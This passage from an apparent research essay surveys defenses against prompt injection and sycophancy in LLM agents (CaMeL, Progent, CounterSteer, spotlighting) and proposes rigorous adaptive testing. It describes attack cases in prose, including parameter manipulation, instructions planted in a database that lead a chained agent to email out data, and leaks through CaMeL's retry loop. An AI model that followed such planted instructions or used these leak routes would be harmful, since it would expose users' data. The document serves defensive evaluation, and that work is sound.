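*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) uses geometry to prove a limit on programs that rewrite prompts. The proof applies to a program that leaves every safe prompt unchanged and whose output changes only slightly when its input does. Suppose prompts lie along a line and those below 1 are safe. The program returns 0.9 for 0.9 and 0.999 for 0.999, so it has to return 1 for 1, and a prompt exactly at the threshold passes through unchanged. Under a further condition on how steeply danger rises past the threshold, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after rewriting.

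Prompts are discrete strings of tokens, so the paper extends a finite set of observations to a continuous space. An unsafe point in that space may not correspond to any text an attacker can type. The theorem also doesn't cover output checks, human review or filters that simply block a prompt, so it leaves out most of the filters companies use.

### Enforcement outside the model

A different approach is to assume that planted text will fool the model, and to restrict what can happen next. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and others published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the content of emails or web pages. It writes a short program to carry out the request. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted content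 and returns values to the program, but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the operator's policies.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize some meeting notes and email the summary to Bob. The program reads the notes, has the quarantined model summarize them, and sends the result to Bob. A request in the notes for a copy of the user's bank statement can't add a step, because the program was complete before anything read the notes. This property, called *control-flow integrity*, means that untrusted text can influence which planned branch the program takes but can't create a new one.

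The plan alone doesn't protect the values inside it. If the program has to look up Bob's address in the notes, an attacker can supply a false one. This is the parameter manipulation that got past CounterSteer. Stopping it requires a policy, such as one that allows private data to go only to people already allowed to read it.

These protections make agents less useful. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite CaMeL's published result on AgentDojo. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with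 more open-ended tasks, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it also completed none of the user's tasks. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own runs on that benchmark because it would have needed extensive policies for each set of tasks.

### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's design is principled, but it has no complete proof. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in how it tracks information. The first arises because CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program assigns it a value under a secret condition. If a high bank balance causes the program to skip an assignment, the unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but it isn't marked as secret. The second comes from a loop that retries blocked programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

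Their alternative is a small programming language for agents with a machine-checked proof of *noninterference*, meaning that data with a restricted label can't affect results that should be independent of it. The proof accounts for the model's randomness but doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. These successes are consistent with the theorem, which restricts how data flows but can't ensure that every permitted flow is harmless.

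A guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database reached the messaging agent in the summary. That agent treated everything from its parent agent as a trusted request, so it also emailed the data to an outside address, even though every agent had followed its own plan. In tests across several models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with a protocol that keeps data and instructions apart when agents communicate.

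*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so an operator can't easily write a rule about a whole run, such as one requiring a particular step to happen eventually.

### An adaptive test of outside enforcement

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues observed that researchers had tested these systems mostly with attacks written beforehand, the same way they had once tested the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. Narisetty's team ran an adaptive test on Progent, which lists the tools an agent may use for a task and the arguments it may give them. Ordinary code enforces the list, but a language model writes it and can extend it as the task proceeds. The attack presented the malicious action to that model as a necessary step that was already authorized.

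The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent and covered the first eight user tasks in each of three parts of AgentDojo. The figures are averages over three runs.

| | No defense | Progent, ready-made attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
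| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held, but the attack was weak. It used one handwritten template, with no search, and on average did worse than the ready-made attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. They did not try the obvious attack on this kind of defense, which is to use only actions the policy already allows. They work for a company that builds such tools, though they state these limits plainly. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Nobody has yet run the same test on CaMeL.

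*APEX* (2026) describes a newer system that checks each action against a contract drawn up from the user's request. The paper reports that none of the inventors' own adaptive attacks succeeded. The system's guarantee explicitly excludes harmful content in a reply that the user authorized.

### Why this does not protect the answer

That exclusion covers nearly all sycophancy. CaMeL, Progent and APEX limit which actions untrusted text can cause. A chatbot that tells a man antibiotics will cure his cold takes no forbidden action, because he asked it to answer. These systems also treat the user's words as the trusted source of instructions, but in sycophancy the pressure comes from those words.

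The same gap exists when an outsider applies the pressure. Suppose an employer asks an agent built on CaMeL to rate a job applicant, and the CV falsely claims that two senior experts ranked him first. The quarantined model reads the claim and returns a high score, and the program records it as planned, so control-flow integrity holds. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's inventors explicitly exclude attacks whose only effect is misleading text. A policy that blocked this attack would have to tell a deserved high score from an undeserved one, which is the judgment the employer wanted from the model.

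Noninterference could protect an answer in one narrow case. If an online form collects the user's opinion in a separate field, a program can keep that field from the model that answers, so the opinion can't affect the answer. But in a conversation, people give their opinions and their evidence in the same sentences. A program can't withhold the opinions until they have been separated from the evidence, and if a language model separates them, the proof doesn't cover its mistakes.

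## A test that would show durable protection

A fix gives durable protection if it keeps attack success below a stated rate, for a stated effort and period, against attackers who know about it, while the model can still do its ordinary work. Testing can't prove this for every possible attacker. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so a low attack success rate means little unless the testers tried hard to break the fix. Most of the requirements below come from specific failures in research on image classifiers or language models. No published study of an inference-time fix appears to meet them all.

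### Write down the claim first

Before the attacks begin, the tester should write down what the attacker controls and can see, how much effort the attacker may spend, what counts as a successful attack, and which cases are excluded. Russinovich settled one of CounterSteer's exclusions only after seeing which attacks had succeeded. It covers tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. His reasons were sensible, but a tester who can choose exclusions after seeing the results can make almost any fix appear to work.

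The test should set a separate limit on the attack success rate for each of the attacker's goals. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes January 2025 experiments by the NIST body now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff tried to make an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email, and the worst was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates for individual tasks were well above or below that. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious script, which can enable further attacks, often succeeded. If the test limited only the average, a fix could pass by stopping the harmless emails while more damaging attacks still succeeded.

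CAISI also had to repair faults in AgentDojo's scenarios and add some of the most damaging goals itself, such as mass theft of files. A common vocabulary for describing attackers would help testers make comparable claims. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft of one that focuses on attacks on AI agents, and is taking comments until December 18.

### Give the attackers the fix

The attackers should get the method, the code, the settings and a copy of the defended system to practice on. The image defense that adds offsets to activations was introduced without an adaptive attack test because its inventors had argued that such an attack was infeasible. Croce and colleagues then broke it with a rough approximation. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about every defense in the system, which they had not done in their own competition.

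The tester should then run the same attack with and without knowledge of the defense. The difference in success rate shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. For MELON, knowledge of the defense raised attack success from 76% to 95%.

Running both versions also checks the attack. An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra information, so a competent one shouldn't do worse with it. Croce and colleagues explicitly require this because the inventors of two of the nine defenses they studied had reported adaptive attacks that were no stronger than ordinary ones. One of the two defenses cleans an image until a second network accepts it. Attacks computed on the bare classifier left the defended one with 56.0% robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defense, accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the undefended classifier's 49.3%.

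If an attack fails, the tester needs evidence that it could have succeeded. The simplest evidence is another defense that the same attack is known to break. Aamir and Bin Adil included such a control in their search for a capitulation direction. The gradient attack on CounterSteer's exact vector had no such control, so its 2 successes in 52 cases are hard to interpret.

### Attack in several ways

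Croce and colleagues tested nine defenses, and no single attack worked best on all of them. Their recommendations extend the 2019 guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which list signs that a defense's score is inflated. The published results for one of the nine already showed such a sign, because a one-step attack beat a many-step one. The recommendations apply fairly directly to language models.

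| Recommendation for image defenses that optimize at run time | Counterpart for a language-model fix |
|---|---|
| Replay attacks on the underlying model, including the near misses | Replay texts that hijack the unprotected model or come close |
| Use black-box attacks to check that the defense beats the underlying model | Run a search that sees only outputs against both versions |
| Attack the full defense with gradients | Optimize text through the edit or filter as well as the model |
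| Approximate any step that blocks gradients | Put a smooth stand-in where the fix rewrites text or makes a yes-or-no decision |
| Average over randomness, or fix the random seed | Repeat each attempt if the fix draws random markers or samples its replies |
| Write an attack for this particular defense | Look for text that the fix's own logic would miss |

Completing the list doesn't prove that a fix is sound. Popovic and colleagues found an image defense that showed none of the five signs of obfuscated gradients and still made its network slightly weaker.

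The attackers have to include people, because people broke every combination in the 2025 study, while automated search broke only 69%. In a short effort, CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the user tasks in one of AgentDojo's simulated settings, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so they exploited something more general than the practice tasks.

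The attackers should also use different strategies. Thousands of rewordings of one trick would make a test look far more thorough than it was.

### Pay outsiders to break it

Developers should attack their own defense first. Nasr and colleagues advise them to try to break it by hand, since they often know best where it is weak. But developers had already tried adaptive attacks on nearly all of the thirteen image defenses that were broken in 2020. Developers have little to gain from breaking their own work, so the test also needs outside attackers who would earn prize money or a publication for doing so.

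Awarding prizes for the first break of each case and for each new strategy would avoid the many variations on earlier successes that made success rates in the 2025 competition hard to interpret.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with little money should therefore start with attacks that have worked on robust models.

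### Keep going until success levels off

A test with a fixed number of attempts can end just before attacks start to succeed. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, attackers had won 0.3% of contests after one round and 11.4% after fifteen, and the rate was still rising. Testers should plot the share of cases broken against the number of attempts, and continue until doubling the attempts raises that share by less than a threshold set in advance.

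A flat curve may only reflect the limits of one attacker. AutoDojo's success against PIGuard barely rose after its second round of rewriting, yet the search by Nasr and colleagues, which had more feedback and attacked a different model, got past the same filter 71% of the time. Once the curve flattens, the tester should therefore try a different kind of attacker and accept the result only if the curve stays flat.

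### What a run of zeros is worth

Suppose that no attack succeeds. How high could the true rate still be? The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, gives this upper limit for x successes in n trials:

upper limit = [x + z²/2 + z · √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 and z² is 3.84. When x is zero, the square root is z/2 and the formula shrinks to

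upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

With 52 trials this is 3.84/55.84, or 6.9%. A perfect score on 52 cases is therefore compatible with an attack that works on one case in fifteen. (A common shortcut, 3/n, gives 5.8%, because it guards against error in one direction only.) Solving for n gives the number of trials needed to get the upper limit, b, down to a chosen level:

n = z² · (1/b − 1)

| Upper limit wanted | Trials needed, all without a success |
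|---|---|
| 5% | 73 |
| 1% | 381 |
| 0.1% | 3,838 |
| 0.001% | about 384,000 |

If one attack succeeds, the number of cases needed for a 1% limit rises from 381 to about 560. The formula can also define when a curve has levelled off. If 381 cases survive the first half of the attacker's budget and none breaks in the second half, the attacker was breaking fewer than 1% of the surviving cases in that half.

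These figures assume that each trial is a full attack on a separate case, using every attempt the budget allows, so 381 messages sent to one case would count as one trial. Near-copies don't count as separate cases. In one of CounterSteer's test sets, 12 of the 52 cases differed from a development example only by letter case or a single space or similar character. Russinovich found this afterwards and reported it. It made no measurable difference there, but it could in another test.

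The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which cases the tester drew, not for attackers who are better than the ones in the test.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

Companies often publish a success rate per attempt, and it is tempting to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker from that. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

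1 − (1 − p)^k

Russinovich's search against CounterSteer allows a check, because he tried 24 wordings on each of 18 cases and reported both rates.

| Attack | Success per attempt | Predicted share of cases broken, k = 24 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hijack | 0.7% | 15.5% (about 3 of 18) | 3 of 18 |
| Parameter manipulation | 30.3% | almost 100% (18 of 18) | 13 of 18 |

The match for tool hijacks is weak evidence for the formula. A rate of 0.7% over 432 attempts is only three successes, and three successes scattered over 18 cases will usually land in three different cases.

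The parameter manipulation results are more informative because they show that some cases were easy to attack with these wordings and others were hard or impossible. If every attempt had a 30.3% chance of success, only about one case in 5,800 would withstand 24 attempts, but 5 of the 18 did. The roughly 131 successes all came from the other 13 cases, where about 42% of attempts worked.

Differences like this always make the formula's prediction too high. As p increases, the chance of a break rises steeply and then levels off, so easy cases raise the average less than impossible ones lower it. For example, if attempts never work on half the cases and work 60% of the time on the rest, the average success rate is 30%. After 24 attempts, the attacker will have broken half the cases, but the formula predicts nearly all of them. CAISI saw the same pattern when it repeated each of its five attacks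 25 times. Average success rose from 57% to 80%, but it would have reached almost 100% if every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of working.

Similar wordings also tend to fail together, which makes each extra attempt less useful. Extra attempts are more useful to an attacker who learns between them, like those in the contests that Jain and colleagues ran. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the attacker's success, so the tester has to measure it at the full budget.

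### Check that the model still works

A fix can stop every attack by stopping the model from doing anything. In Russinovich's comparison, a program that restricted which tools the agent could use cut attack success on gpt-oss-20b to zero, but the agent completed only 10.9% as many ordinary tasks as before. He therefore rejects any setting that makes the defended model fail to act more often than the undefended model does when not under attack. A tester should set that limit in advance, along with a minimum completion rate for ordinary tasks.

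Length limits can similarly make a fix look stronger than it is. If the model reaches its limit halfway through obeying an attacker, a program that checks outcomes will record the attack as a failure. The tester should therefore give every version the same generous limit and count the replies that reach it.

The undefended model needs repeated runs too. In Russinovich's tests without a defense, attack success rates on the same AgentDojo cases ranged from 43.2% to 48.9%, even though he set the models to always pick the most likely token. A fix that appears to lower the rate by three points might therefore have had no effect.

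### Don't let one model keep score

Nasr and colleagues warn that the kinds of text that fool a model can also fool a model used to judge it. A program that checks whether money moved is more reliable, though programs also make mistakes. In an early run by Aamir and Bin Adil, the scores showed a small model answering every trivia question correctly. A language model had graded the answers properly, but the program reading its verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT". They caught the mistake because they had already read transcripts containing wrong answers. Reading a sample by hand and looking for impossible totals takes very little effort.

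Even a flawless testing program needs to define what counts as a successful attack. CounterSteer's figure of 13 of 18 for parameter manipulation includes every case in which the planted text changed the value the attacker was targeting. The figure falls to 1 of 18 if the attacker's exact text has to arrive unchanged. A thief trying to send a payment to a specific account needs that exact match, but someone who only wants to corrupt a record doesn't. The written claim should specify which count applies, and the tester should publish both.

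### What a sycophancy test must add

A sycophancy fix could pass all of this by making the model disagree with users even when they are right. Buchan's steering vector also made Llama less likely to agree that the Earth is round, so the test needs to check that the model still agrees with true statements.

It also needs valid corrections, where the model starts out wrong and the user is right. Aamir and Bin Adil kept 30 questions that each model had first answered wrongly for this purpose. But their scripted user expressed doubt without naming an answer, so a model that gave up a wrong answer still had to find the right one by itself. In a fairer test, the user would name an answer every time, the right one in half the conversations and a wrong one in the other half, and push equally hard in both. A simple score is then

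discernment = share of right corrections accepted − share of wrong corrections accepted

A model that always gives in or never gives in scores zero. One that accepts 90% of right corrections and 10% of wrong ones scores 80 points. The tester should also publish both percentages, because a model that accepts 80% of right corrections and no wrong ones gets the same score but behaves differently.

Some models also drop their answer without committing to another. Llama-3.2-1B did this in 8.2% of the episodes in which its first answer was correct, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in 1.4%. A fix that made a model evasive would turn wrong answers into non-answers, and counting only wrong answers would make that fix look successful.

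The conversations have to be long, because a model that resists pressure for 5 turns can still give in by turn 25. The user should also be able to start again in a new chat, as real users can.

The largest gap in the existing research is the lack of a test against a simulated user optimized to defeat the fix. A language model could play this user, given a description of the fix and its settings and a record of earlier conversations, and rewarded whenever the defended model asserts something false. It should be free to pretend to agree, or to mention the wrong answer in passing as though it were settled. It would develop its tactics on one set of questions and then apply them to a new set, as CAISI's red-teamers did with user tasks. Comparing it with a second simulated user, trained the same way but given no information about the fix, would show how much knowing about the fix helps an attacker.

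The questions need settled answers, so that nobody has to judge whether the model gave in or heard a good argument.

### Repeat it

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. The adapted version implies that for any fixed set of guardrails on an AI system, some prompt gets past them. NIST, where Vassilev works, cites the proof as a reason to abandon "one and done" security. He instead recommends constant red-teaming, updating the guardrails after each discovery, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

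The theorem shows that such a prompt exists but doesn't estimate how long an attacker would need to find it. It therefore supports repeating the test, but not on any particular schedule. Updating after each discovery also isn't enough by itself, because checking the new version against the prompt that led to the update is a static test.

A fix is worth retesting once it is published, because far more people can then study it, and again when the model changes. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, but it was less resistant to attacks written specifically for it. Sycophancy fixes need retesting too, because the most effective pressure differs between models. CounterSteer has to be fitted separately to each model, so each fit is in effect a new fix with no track record.

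### Three fixes put to the test

The table applies most of these requirements to a prompt-level fix, a hidden-state edit against prompt injection, and the gated steering against sycophancy that Tripathi and colleagues tested on questions about hospital records.

| Requirement | Spotlighting | CounterSteer | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| States who the attacker is | Yes | Yes, in detail | Only a scripted user |
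| Attackers know the fix | In part: contestants knew the method but not the markers | Yes, down to the exact vector | No |
| Same attack with and without that knowledge | No | No | No |
| Several kinds of attack, and people | Yes | Several automated attacks; human attacks only replayed | No |
| Effort raised until success levels off | Not needed, since cheap attacks succeeded | No | No |
| Outsiders with something to gain | Yes | None known | None known |
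| Ordinary work checked | Yes | Yes, including failure to act | Yes, but with no user who insists on a right value |
| Tested on more than one model | Yes, by several teams | Five models, by its inventor | Two models, by its inventors |
| Result | Fails | Fails on parameter manipulation; open on tool hijacks | Open |

Spotlighting has had the most thorough test of the three, and it failed. In Russinovich's search, the 24 wordings achieved parameter manipulation in all 18 cases despite spotlighting, and 59.5% of attempts worked, compared with 70.8% without a defense. Both he and Nasr and colleagues tested the version that puts delimiters around text, which its inventors had advised against. But the version with random markers also did poorly, with 53% of teams beating it on GPT-4o-mini in one set-up of the LLMail-Inject contest. None of these studies attacked the version that encodes the text.

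CounterSteer comes closest to a proper test, but its results could support only a narrow claim. AutoDojo still succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, which rules out a general claim that attacks stay below 1%. A narrower claim is still possible for tool hijacks in tasks where the user hasn't told the agent to obey a document. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks never succeeded in 141 such cases, which puts an upper limit of 2.7% on their success rate. The 2,052 replayed contest attacks also all failed, which would put the limit near 0.2%, but only for texts that people had written against other models and defenses. To support a 1% limit against attackers who know the fix, people and programs that have the vector and can write whatever they like would need to make 381 full attacks without a success.

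The first step for gated steering would be to test it against a user who knows about the gate and avoids the open demands that trigger it. A few dozen conversations might be enough to show whether the large test is worth running.

### What it would cost

If each of 381 cases gets up to 320 attempts, the budget Google's researchers gave their agent teams, one full attack takes at most about 122,000 attempts. Running three attacks, one with knowledge of the fix, one without that knowledge, and one on the undefended model, takes up to about 366,000. That is about the number of emails people sent in the first phase of LLMail-Inject. This many attempts is a lot for a university group but manageable for a company with millions of users.

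Most fixes won't need the full test. If attacks succeed on 30% of cases, the chance of seeing no success in the first ten is under 3%, so trying ten cases with a good attacker will expose nearly every fix that weak. Only fixes that withstand all ten need to be tested on the other 371.

Cost has also come up in official consultations. In January 2026, CAISI asked for evidence on securing AI agents, partly to develop evaluation methods (Federal Register, 2026). The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes the replies. ACT, a trade group for app developers, warned that guidance that assumes the computing capacity of the largest companies would exclude small ones. Google asked for shared agent benchmarks, and Lockheed Martin was among those who wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Sharing would cut costs because a small developer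 could start from attacks that others had found. But a shared collection becomes a static test once people designing new fixes have read it, so someone would still have to pay for the development of new attacks.

Many uses don't need so high a standard. For an assistant that only suggests recipes, a fix that stops well-known attacks may be enough, and testing it shouldn't require 381 attack campaigns. But Princeton argued in its reply that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. If operators applied those figures to attacks, they would have to run between 3,838 and about 384,000 campaigns without one succeeding. The upper figure is too high for any realistic test, so such systems need limits outside the model however well a fix scores.

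A weaker test is therefore reasonable if the developer makes a weaker claim, such as that the fix stops a named set of known attacks. The claim should expire when the stakes change, for instance when the recipe assistant gains the power to order and pay for groceries. Sycophancy is harder to sort by stakes because the same person may ask a general chatbot which film to watch and then whether to finish a course of antibiotics. An operator could apply a stricter fix to medical questions, but would need a reliable way to recognize them, and a user who wanted agreement could try to disguise the question.
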